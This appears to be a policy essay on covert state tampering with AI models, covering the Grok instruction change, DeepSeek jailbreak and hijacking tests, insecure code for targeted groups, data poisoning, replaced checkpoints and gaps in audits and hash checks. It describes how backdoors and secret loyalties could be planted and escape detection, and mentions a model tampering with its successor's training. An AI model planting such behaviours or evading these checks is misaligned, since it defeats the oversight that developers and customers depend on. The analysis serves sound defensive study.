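An incident at xAI shows how easily one person can alter a chatbot and how quickly users can notice. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. Users noticed within hours, but the change was crude and affected the instructions rather than the weights. A subtler change to the weights might have lasted much longer.

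### Fewer people in the loop

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that automation could make a conspiracy of this kind much smaller. Leaders who want to do something illegitimate have usually needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse or talk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems take over more of the research, so fewer people handle the data and the code.
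2. If those systems simply obey the company's leaders, they will not refuse an order or call a journalist.
3. A very small group, or even one person, can then have them build a secret loyalty into the next model.
4. That model helps to train its successor and passes the loyalty on.

Crypto AG's owners had to prepare a weakness for each new product, which the final step would make unnecessary. Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models partly in response to this warning. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar danger with no human conspirator, in which a model develops its own goals and tampers with its successor's training.

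Developers' figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

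These figures measure how much of the work is automated, but whether tampering stays secret depends on who can see it. A developer could automate most of its research and still keep logs that hundreds of employees can read. It could also have AI systems check every training example, which no human team could manage, so automation might make tampering easier to catch. But the same owner would choose those systems, write their instructions and decide who sees their reports. So the share of work that is automated matters less than whether someone outside the owner's control can inspect the records.

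### What a customer can examine

Customers either send requests to a hosted AI model, which runs on the vendor's computers, or use downloadable weights, which they run themselves or through another company.

| | Hosted by the vendor | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor change the model later? | Yes, without telling anyone | Only by releasing a new version |
| Can it give one customer a different model? | Yes | Yes, but customers can compare their files |
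| What can outsiders test? | The model's answers | Its answers, weights and internal activity |
| Who receives what users type? | The vendor | Whoever runs the model |

A covert owner that hosted its model would have powers that Crypto AG's owners lacked. It could change the model without sending anyone to the customer, and it would receive users' requests without intercepting them. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that DeepSeek's app sends American users' data back to China. This is a political committee's accusation, not a test result, but any hosted service has to receive what its users type. An intelligence agency that mainly wanted information might therefore leave the model alone and read the requests.

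Whoever runs a model's downloadable weights can also affect what users see. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek R1's answers differed significantly from those of other models, but those from a version hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. The comparison models were mostly Western, and the researchers concede that Chinese ones might have given a different result. Still, the gap between the two versions of R1 suggests that a customer cannot predict what the model will do from the vendor's name alone.

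### DeepSeek and the US government's tests

If outsiders can ever tell whether a state has tampered with a model, they should have a good chance with DeepSeek. The company is subject to China's content rules and intelligence law, foreigners use its models widely, and anyone can examine the weights.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks and announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025). According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the findings. One group of tests measured agent hijacking through hidden instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection.

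| Test | DeepSeek model | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Matched misleading Communist Party talking points, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |
| Matched misleading Communist Party talking points, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2 to 3% |

Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the hidden instructions on average 12 times as often as agents based on leading US models.

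Weak defences endanger customers, but they do not look like a planted backdoor, because they help criminals and rival intelligence services as much as they help the Chinese state. CAISI's tests of a later Chinese model are also evidence against the idea that China wants its models to be easy to hijack. In 2026, CAISI tried public hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although attacks designed for that model were more successful. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek had put less work into security.

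The political slant more plausibly comes from the state, but through its published rules. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a similar pattern in a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI used a larger set of questions this time, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) A developer trying to obey domestic censors would produce this pattern, whereas one trying to influence foreigners would have little reason to concentrate on Chinese.

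CAISI, the evaluator, has interests too, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone who distrusts CAISI can download the same weights and repeat the tests, whereas Crypto AG's customers had no similar way to check an accusation in a newspaper.

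### Worse code for Tibet?

CrowdStrike's study comes closer to the kind of sabotage that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, in which a coding model gives selected users insecure programs. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each combination to each model five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the security of every answer. A person checked 85 of the scores and found that the AI judge had identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

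DeepSeek R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19 per cent of the time when given no description of the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

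R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost never did. Its reasoning, which users can read, often contained a full plan for the task before R1 declined it in the final answer. CrowdStrike tested the raw model, so the refusals came from the weights. DeepSeek also trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and the resulting smaller model often showed even stronger biases. This suggests that training on R1's answers can pass its biases to models first built elsewhere.

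In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site, but anyone could open the administrators' page without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. If DeepSeek trained R1 to treat the Falun Gong or the Uyghurs as bad subjects, the model may have learned to behave badly in general when they come up. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

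The effect itself is uncertain. A critique in Lawfare suggests that CrowdStrike may have picked its worst example, because it gave an exact rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The sample sizes lend this objection some support. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable programs. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent suggests that the highest of 121 such results would be near 25 per cent by luck alone. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the same effect appearing in several related subjects, but CrowdStrike did not publish the figures needed to judge how strong that pattern is.

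A team that informally tried to repeat the study, in work gersonkroiz described on the forum LessWrong, found no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a neutral prompt. The team collected only 100 answers per prompt, five for each of 20 tasks, so chance could easily hide a gap of eight percentage points. They also lacked details of CrowdStrike's method and had no background in security. A reader of the post noticed that the judge had marked 85 per cent of the ordinary programs as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. The failed replication therefore does not refute CrowdStrike's result, but that result is not settled either.

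Even if the effect is real, it would make a poor tool for espionage. About eight extra vulnerable programs in every hundred would be hard to exploit unless the state knew which ones they were. The triggers are also among the first words a suspicious tester would try, and CrowdStrike admits that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. A careful state would pick a less obvious trigger, such as the naming habits of a particular defence contractor. The DeepSeek case shows that outsiders can find a broad political bias in downloadable weights and still be unable to tell whether it is deliberate. Similarly, Crypto AG's customers found a weak algorithm and took it for a mistake.

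### Whether customers would leave

A government that stopped trusting Crypto AG had to replace its machines in every embassy at once, because sender and recipient needed compatible equipment. AI models do not have to be compatible with each other, so a company can use one vendor's model for customer service and another's for programming. Many vendors accept requests in nearly the same format, so moving a simple application may take little more than changing the address it sends requests to and some testing.

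Larger customers would find it harder to switch developers, because they may have trained a model on their own records, built agents around its behavior or spent months getting security approval for it. These obstacles would delay a switch, but customers would still have plenty of other developers to choose from. Western agencies dealt with Crypto AG's competitors by recruiting or undermining them. A state that owned one AI developer would have to do the same to several much larger companies, some of them in hostile countries.

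Suspicion alone does not drive most users away. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that September, despite months of public warnings. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million requests in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Price is one likely attraction, although CAISI found in 2025 that a comparable US model was 35 per cent cheaper to use than V3.1. By May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the new model cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, but its abilities were about eight months behind the leading models.

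Governments, the customers an intelligence agency would most want to keep, have been more cautious. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of R1's release. Many other users run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers or on an American company's, so DeepSeek receives none of their requests.

### A verdict on each premise

Ownership would be enough only if a state could control a developer without appearing to. An open connection to a state drives away the governments it most wants to spy on, while the developers those governments trust are the hardest to buy in secret. The premises hold to different degrees:

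- **An owner can decide what the company builds.** This is true of anyone with real control, but a state could probably not acquire a leading developer covertly. A controlling executive or a small data supplier is a more realistic target.
- **It can hide the decision from most of the staff.** A few people could plant a behaviour today, but they would struggle to keep it from colleagues for years as long as those colleagues can read the data and logs. The premise becomes much stronger if automation leaves the owner in charge of every check.
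- **Customers cannot detect the result.** This is likely to be true of a narrow behaviour with a well-chosen trigger, above all in a hosted model. It is false of a broad bias in weights that anyone can download.
- **Customers keep buying.** Many ordinary users would, at least while the evidence was ambiguous and the price was good. Governments and defence companies have alternatives, and they would be among the first to leave.

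## Is there an AI equivalent of a weakened standard?

A state that owned one AI developer would control one company's models. A state that influenced a standard could reach every company that followed it. Dual EC needed three things to work:

1. The standard fixed exact constants, which vendors copied into their products.
2. Certification and government purchasing gave vendors a reason to use those constants unchanged.
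3. Whoever chose the constants could know a secret relation between them.

AI standards already have some of the second but nothing like the other two. Some things that developers share or must install come closer to those two.

### What AI standards ask for

NIST, which standardised Dual EC, published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. One entry recommends that a system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented", but does not name a test or a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. One of its controls is to "define and document a process for recording the provenance of data". Two companies could comply while using completely different data and models.

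European law gives standards more force. Under the AI Act of 2024, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, while a company that doesn't has to prove that it meets them. This resembles the pressure that certification put on users of Dual EC. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. But the first of these AI standards to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management, which again means procedures and records.

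NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name reflects an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre mostly works on how to test models and handle incidents. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, NIST asks for public comment on draft advice about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

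None of these documents specifies which weights a developer should use. The AI Act does contain one exact constant, the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. That number only determines which rules apply and is not part of any model's calculations.

Cryptographers can specify a good random-number generator in a few pages, but developers can find good model weights only by training. Developers also replace their models within months, while a standard takes years. A standard that supplied the random numbers used in training would be a closer match for Dual EC. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever picks those numbers can hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of model. But developers don't need such a standard, because they can easily generate the numbers themselves.

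Banerjee and Aarne point out that no framework yet maps the threats to a model's integrity, defines levels of security or gives concrete advice on defence. They want NIST to fill this gap with voluntary standards. Until it does, a state has no such standard to corrupt, but developers also have no agreed way to tell whether their protection is good enough.

### Components that many developers share

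Many developers start from a base model that somebody else has trained and train it further. They copy billions of exact weights whose origin they cannot check, which is a more extreme version of copying Q. No standards body has approved these weights, but developers choose them because they are good and often free.

Reuse of both models and datasets is fairly concentrated. Researchers at Stanford University reported that 63 per cent of the new adapted models released in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Chinese ones. A Mozilla study of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 found that at least 64 per cent were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Both figures are more than a year old and give an unused model the same weight as a popular one. The largest developers train their own base models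 from scratch, so a tampered public model would not reach them through reuse.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on AI in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They warn that tampering with a shared component can create "common-mode risk", in which otherwise unconnected organisations fail in the same way. In one of their scenarios, an AI assistant helps diagnose faults in an electricity grid. Someone tampers with a document source or model update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts the advice, and other automated tools reuse the same false information. The review explains how such a failure could spread but does not estimate how likely it is.

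Developers can also share a grading model. In post-training, they sometimes have one model score many possible answers and then train another to prefer those with high scores. A bias in the grader therefore affects every model trained on its scores. UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, illustrates the risk. Its first version gave the top score of 10 to 2,628 answers, many of which should have got a 1. Developers had already trained models on the collection when Argilla, a data company, noticed the mistake.

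The error was accidental, and Argilla could find it because the answers and their scores were public. A saboteur would choose a subtler bias than high scores for bad answers, and many developers keep their grading models private.

To get access to the shared component, a state would still have to own the supplier, recruit someone there or break in. A popular base model can be as widely used as a standard, but a state cannot tamper with it by sitting on a committee. Its users can also switch to another model without losing a certificate. That would change if a government required its suppliers to build on one approved model or train with one approved grader.

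### A test that misses the tampering

A state could influence what evaluators look for instead of changing the components. The laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls did not notice that the approved random-number generator in them never ran. A standard test for AI models could have a similar blind spot, by design or by accident.

One official test is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. A model with a planted tendency to insert bugs into American software could get the same score as one without it. This isn't a flaw in DualChem, which doesn't test for tampering, but a buyer might mistake a good result on official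 tests for evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

Evaluators have good reason to keep their questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models on the answers. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST now grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy makes the scores more meaningful, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what the test leaves out.

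In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the actions of a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The definition therefore doesn't cover them, which leaves a gap in the guidance.

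The agencies had a sensible reason for this. They wanted a term for agents that misbehave without anyone telling them to, and existing rules on cybersecurity incidents already deal with attackers. But an operator who catches an agent copying files may not know at first whether somebody planted the behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the practices ask operators to preserve the weights and the agent's environment for investigation. This helps because an investigator would need both to look for a planted behaviour.

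Leaving a check out of a standard is also much less powerful than choosing Q. It only hides tampering, so the state needs a second operation to plant the behaviour. And since TrojAI found no reliable check for large language models, a standard without one is poor evidence of sabotage. It would be more suspicious if somebody had a useful check removed from a draft without giving a reason.

### Location checks on Nvidia's chips

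A government can also require a feature in the chips that AI developers use. Most developers train their models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there through other countries.

In May 2025 members of Congress from both parties proposed a way to catch the smugglers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to make companies equip exported chips with location verification. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also told the government to explore such features. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method:

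1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal.
2. The chip replies and proves its identity cryptographically.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled there from Malaysia would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, and the smuggler could only make the reply slower.

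China objected before any of this became law. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited the American proposals and unnamed American experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence that an H20 contained such a feature.

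Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them. The following week it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. It argued that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper chip. Nvidia accepted optional software that the customer controls but opposed permanent controls in the hardware.

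The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. Clipper would have let officials decrypt telephone calls, while a location check reveals where a chip is. A kill switch in a data centre that runs a hospital's systems would be more dangerous than either, but the bill did not require one. Like Clipper, the chip bill was at least public. Foreign buyers could go elsewhere, and Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from using the H20, above all for government work. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so this advice is not clear evidence that its officials believed the accusation.

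American industry opposed the bill too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

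The bill became more flexible. A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets the commerce secretary accept data-centre inspections or regular statements from a trusted American company instead of a signal from the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the June text says only that nothing in the section directs the secretary to require a kill switch, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, which stops short of a ban. The secretary could also demand "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying whether they would create new vulnerabilities.

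By early December 2026 the bill had not passed, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia had changed course amid investigations into smuggling. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips and already covered more than 100,000 of them.

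An export rule would put more pressure on companies than NIST's certification did, because they could not legally export a chip that broke the rule. But the location check has no equivalent of the secret behind Dual EC. Someone who stole a chip's identity key could make another machine pass as that chip, but could not use the key to read or change a model trained on the chip.

The software around the check is a greater risk. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes a program that customers install to monitor their chips and that exchanges signals with servers run by Nvidia. SolarWinds' Orion was also monitoring software. Intruders who tampered with an update to Nvidia's program, Fleet Intelligence, might get a similar foothold in data centres where developers train models. How much they could do there would depend on the program's permissions.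 Security specialists quoted by TRT World think a location check need not weaken a chip's security. That may well be true of a carefully built one, but every data centre would still have to trust one more program.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Whoever issued the licences might then be able to stop a chip by withholding one. China's accusation of remote shutdown would fit that proposal much better than it fits the location check.

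### Evaluators and auditors as a channel

The NSA could use NIST because vendors trusted NIST and NIST trusted the NSA. Official evaluators of AI are in a similar position. CAISSI is part of NIST and wrote the October practices with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The two centers ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to both of them. The reports would show defenders which protections fail, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems and could use the same information to do so.

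Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure. These teams are probably among the best for the job, but they would also learn how to get into the systems where American companies train models for the whole world. Foreign customers might reasonably worry about that.

Private auditors will gain access too. The October practices advise developers to work with independent external auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that also provides for an external auditor. A state that recruited someone at an auditing firm could learn which checks a planted behaviour has to evade, or get a tampered model approved. It might also persuade the auditor to recommend a compromised monitoring tool to every client, which would be the closest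 parallel to Dual EC.

There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. An auditor also has less power over the product than NIST had. NIST decided which constants vendors could certify, whereas an auditor only needs to read a model's weights, training data and logs, and a developer can refuse permission to change them.

Shutting auditors out would be worse. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors are better at finding hidden objectives when they can see a model's weights and training data. Outside auditors with that access are also one of the few checks on a covert owner or a disloyal executive. A developer can reduce the danger by using several auditors who choose their own methods and answer to different governments or clients. A state would then have to corrupt all of them, or find a behaviour none of them could detect.

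### Safeguards that transfer

The most useful lessons from Dual EC are about how to write standards, and the first is to draft them in public. CAISSI has done this with its advice on measuring uplift, and the June version of the chip bill would make the commerce secretary consult the public before issuing a final rule. The White House, by contrast, finalised its voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden framework leaves out an important check, or who asked for the omission, though officials may have had good reasons for keeping some of the tests secret.

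Public drafts are not enough, though. Researchers criticised Dual EC before NIST published the final standard, and NIST kept it anyway. A standards body also has to answer objections and explain its choices in public. NIST would have had to say where Q came from. For an AI test, this means explaining why evaluators chose each check and dropped others, and naming everyone who contributed, including intelligence agencies.

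Evaluators can do some of this without revealing secret questions. Before a test, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions. When they retire the test, they can release the questions so that anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the questions since the fingerprint was published, but not that the evaluators had chosen them well.

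Approving more than one option also helps. NIST's standard offered three generators besides Dual EC, and vendors that used only those were safe from its backdoor. Likewise, the chip bill would let companies prove a chip's location in several ways, and AI developers can compare results from different graders or base models. But alternatives help only if vendors are free to choose them. Juniper already had an approved generator when, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon insisted on Dual EC.

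## Does build-system compromise carry over to a training run?

The SolarWinds intruders altered what went into the company's software build, and SolarWinds compiled, signed and shipped the result. They did this without owning any part of the company or influencing a standard. An AI developer also turns inputs into a finished file on its own machines and releases it under its own name, so a state could try the same attack. Breaking in would be much the same, but the later steps would differ because training turns examples into behaviour far less predictably than a compiler turns source code into a program, and developers have much weaker ways to check the result.

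### The build and the training run side by side

Each stage of a software build has a rough counterpart in the training pipeline. In the table, a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file.

| Software build | Training pipeline | What an intruder could change | What might show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, and the programs that filter it and run the training | Examples in a dataset, or a filter's rules | Hashes of the stored data and a log of who changed what |
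| Compiler at work | Training run | The data that reaches the model, or a checkpoint | Signed checkpoints and a record of the data used at each step |
| Finished program | Final weights | The file itself | Comparison with the last recorded checkpoint |
| Signed update | Released model, including compressed copies | The file on a download site, or the copy on the vendor's servers | The developer's signature and regular checks of the running copy |

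The first row combines two very different things, the programs that run the training and the filters that remove harmful text from the data. The programs are ordinary software, so a developer can protect them with the same reviews and provenance records as any other code. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an intruder could replace a filter with a less accurate version, and they suggest planting samples that the filter should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter.

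Data is harder to guard because so much of it comes from outside the company. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a company building an AI agent may download its base model and collect records of completed tasks from the web before it does any training. When they tricked a teacher model with hidden instructions, the attacker didn't need access to the company's dataset, so a company attacked this way would find no intrusion in its logs. The attack affected only 200 of about 4,000 records in one environment and 1,242 of about 54,000 in the other.

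### What a signature proves

A signature on a model's final weights proves that the developer released them, not that the training was clean. If the training data included poisoned examples, the developer's signature on the resulting weights would still be valid, just as SolarWinds' signature was valid on the tampered Orion updates.

Once FireEye's analysts became suspicious, they could find the lines added to the Orion update. A behaviour planted in a model is harder to locate because training usually spreads it across many weights that also affect other behaviour.

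The SolarWinds group slipped test code into an Orion release before adding its backdoor. An intruder who poisons training data would have even more reason to rehearse, because poisoned data changes only the probability of a behaviour, but a rehearsal on a leading model would take a whole training run. However, this intruder could leave early, because a behaviour the model has learned stays in the weights unless later training removes it. The SolarWinds group had to keep its SUNSPOT malware on the build server to insert the backdoor.

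A new version of a hosted model also reaches users faster than the Orion update did, because every user gets it as soon as the vendor switches over. Orion's customers had to download and install the update, and some never did. The vendor of a hosted model can withdraw a version just as quickly, which SolarWinds could not do with software on its customers' servers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that vendors regularly check that the hash of the running model matches that of the approved version, and that more than one person approve each release. These measures protect against someone swapping the model on the servers, but not against a behaviour already in the approved version.

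### A checkpoint replaced midway

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. At each save, the developer's software hashes the checkpoint, signs the hash and stores it on a separate system. After step 60,000, an intruder replaces the latest checkpoint with a version trained elsewhere to put bugs into certain customers' code. A hardware fault then stops the run, and the developer has to resume from that checkpoint.

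If the software recalculates the hash before loading the file, it will get a different value from the signed one. The developer then knows that somebody has changed the file or that it is damaged. The check would catch even a single altered bit, however subtle the new behaviour is, because it tests the file and not what the model does.

Comparing hashes works for a saved checkpoint because the checkpoint should never change. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no stable hash to compare them with, as Banerjee and Aarne note. If an intruder alters the weights between two saves, the developer's software will hash and sign the tampered version.

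Suppose an intruder adds 250 poisoned documents to the dataset before training begins. Every checkpoint will still match its signed hash, because the developer's own machines produced it by the normal procedure.

| What the intruder changes | Does the checkpoint match its signed hash? | What else could expose the change? |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint, after the developer signs its hash | No | Nothing else is necessary |
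| The weights, between two saves | Yes | Repeating the steps between the saves |
| The dataset, after the developer hashes it | Yes | Comparing the dataset with its own hash |
| The dataset, before the developer hashes it | Yes | Inspecting the data or testing the model |

Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer would have to keep to be able to repeat any training step, including the weights before and after the step, the batch of data and the random numbers. They expect storage to become a bottleneck. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, before counting anything else on the list. Saving only a hash of the weights at each step would take a few megabytes, but the developer would still need the weights themselves to repeat a step.

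### Is poisoned data the greater threat?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main threat to a model's integrity. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they think those are easier to detect. For example, they say that setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros in the file, and that adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the errors the developer recorded for earlier checkpoints.

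Both of these examples are crude sabotage. An intruder who trains a checkpoint on a few hundred poisoned examples leaves no block of zeros, and the model's error on ordinary text may barely change if the poisoned behaviour appears only after a trigger. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned remained good at their ordinary tasks. Draguns and colleagues wrote a hidden check directly into a model's weights. When they advise signing checkpoints, Banerjee and Aarne themselves assume that an intruder might swap in a separately trained model. Their examples therefore show only that clumsy changes to the weights are easy to notice, which is not enough to support the ranking.

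Ranking poisoned data above a replaced checkpoint seems easier to justify on grounds of access. Anybody can post text on the web, whereas the weights are among a developer's most closely guarded files. Poisoned data that gets in early also passes every later hash check. But a state that had already broken in might well prefer to replace a checkpoint, because it could train the tampered version on its own machines and test it until the behaviour was reliable. Someone who poisons a pre-training dataset cannot do that. So poisoned data is probably the more likely threat, but a replaced checkpoint could do more harm at a developer that does not compare hashes.

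Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne also calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029 per cent of the data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

The task is harder than the percentage suggests, because the attacker would need 250,000 documents instead of 250, and the developer would have to collect all of them. The calculation also applies the result to a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and it assumes that the filter misses documents at random. If the poisoned documents resemble one another, a filter that catches one may catch nearly all of them. But an attacker who has studied the filter may get nearly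 all of them through, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

### Why nobody repeats the training to check it

Rebuilding a program costs little, but repeating one of the largest training runs would tie up thousands of chips again and cost about as much as the original run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) considers repeating a run impractical even for checking the claims in academic papers, where the models are much smaller.

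Even without tampering, two training runs with the same inputs would rarely produce identical weights. Computers round results, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. Most programming languages calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. In a large training run, many chips add their partial results together in an order that can vary. Each step starts from the weights from the previous step, so the tiny differences accumulate. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors may struggle to rule out tampering if they cannot reproduce a run. They call for research on deterministic training, in which the same inputs would always give the same weights.

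Even repeating the training run would not reveal a poisoned dataset, which is the largest gap. Anyone who trains on the same data will get the same poisoned model, just as anyone who compiled Juniper's altered source code would have got the same altered firewall.

### Compressed copies

One step between training and use does resemble compiling. Many people who run a model on their own computers use a compressed, or quantized, copy that stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer often makes this copy, and the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover it.

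Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could rebuild compressed copies of models. They examined the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face of models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild a copy bit for bit. By contrast, anyone can rebuild most Debian packages bit for bit.

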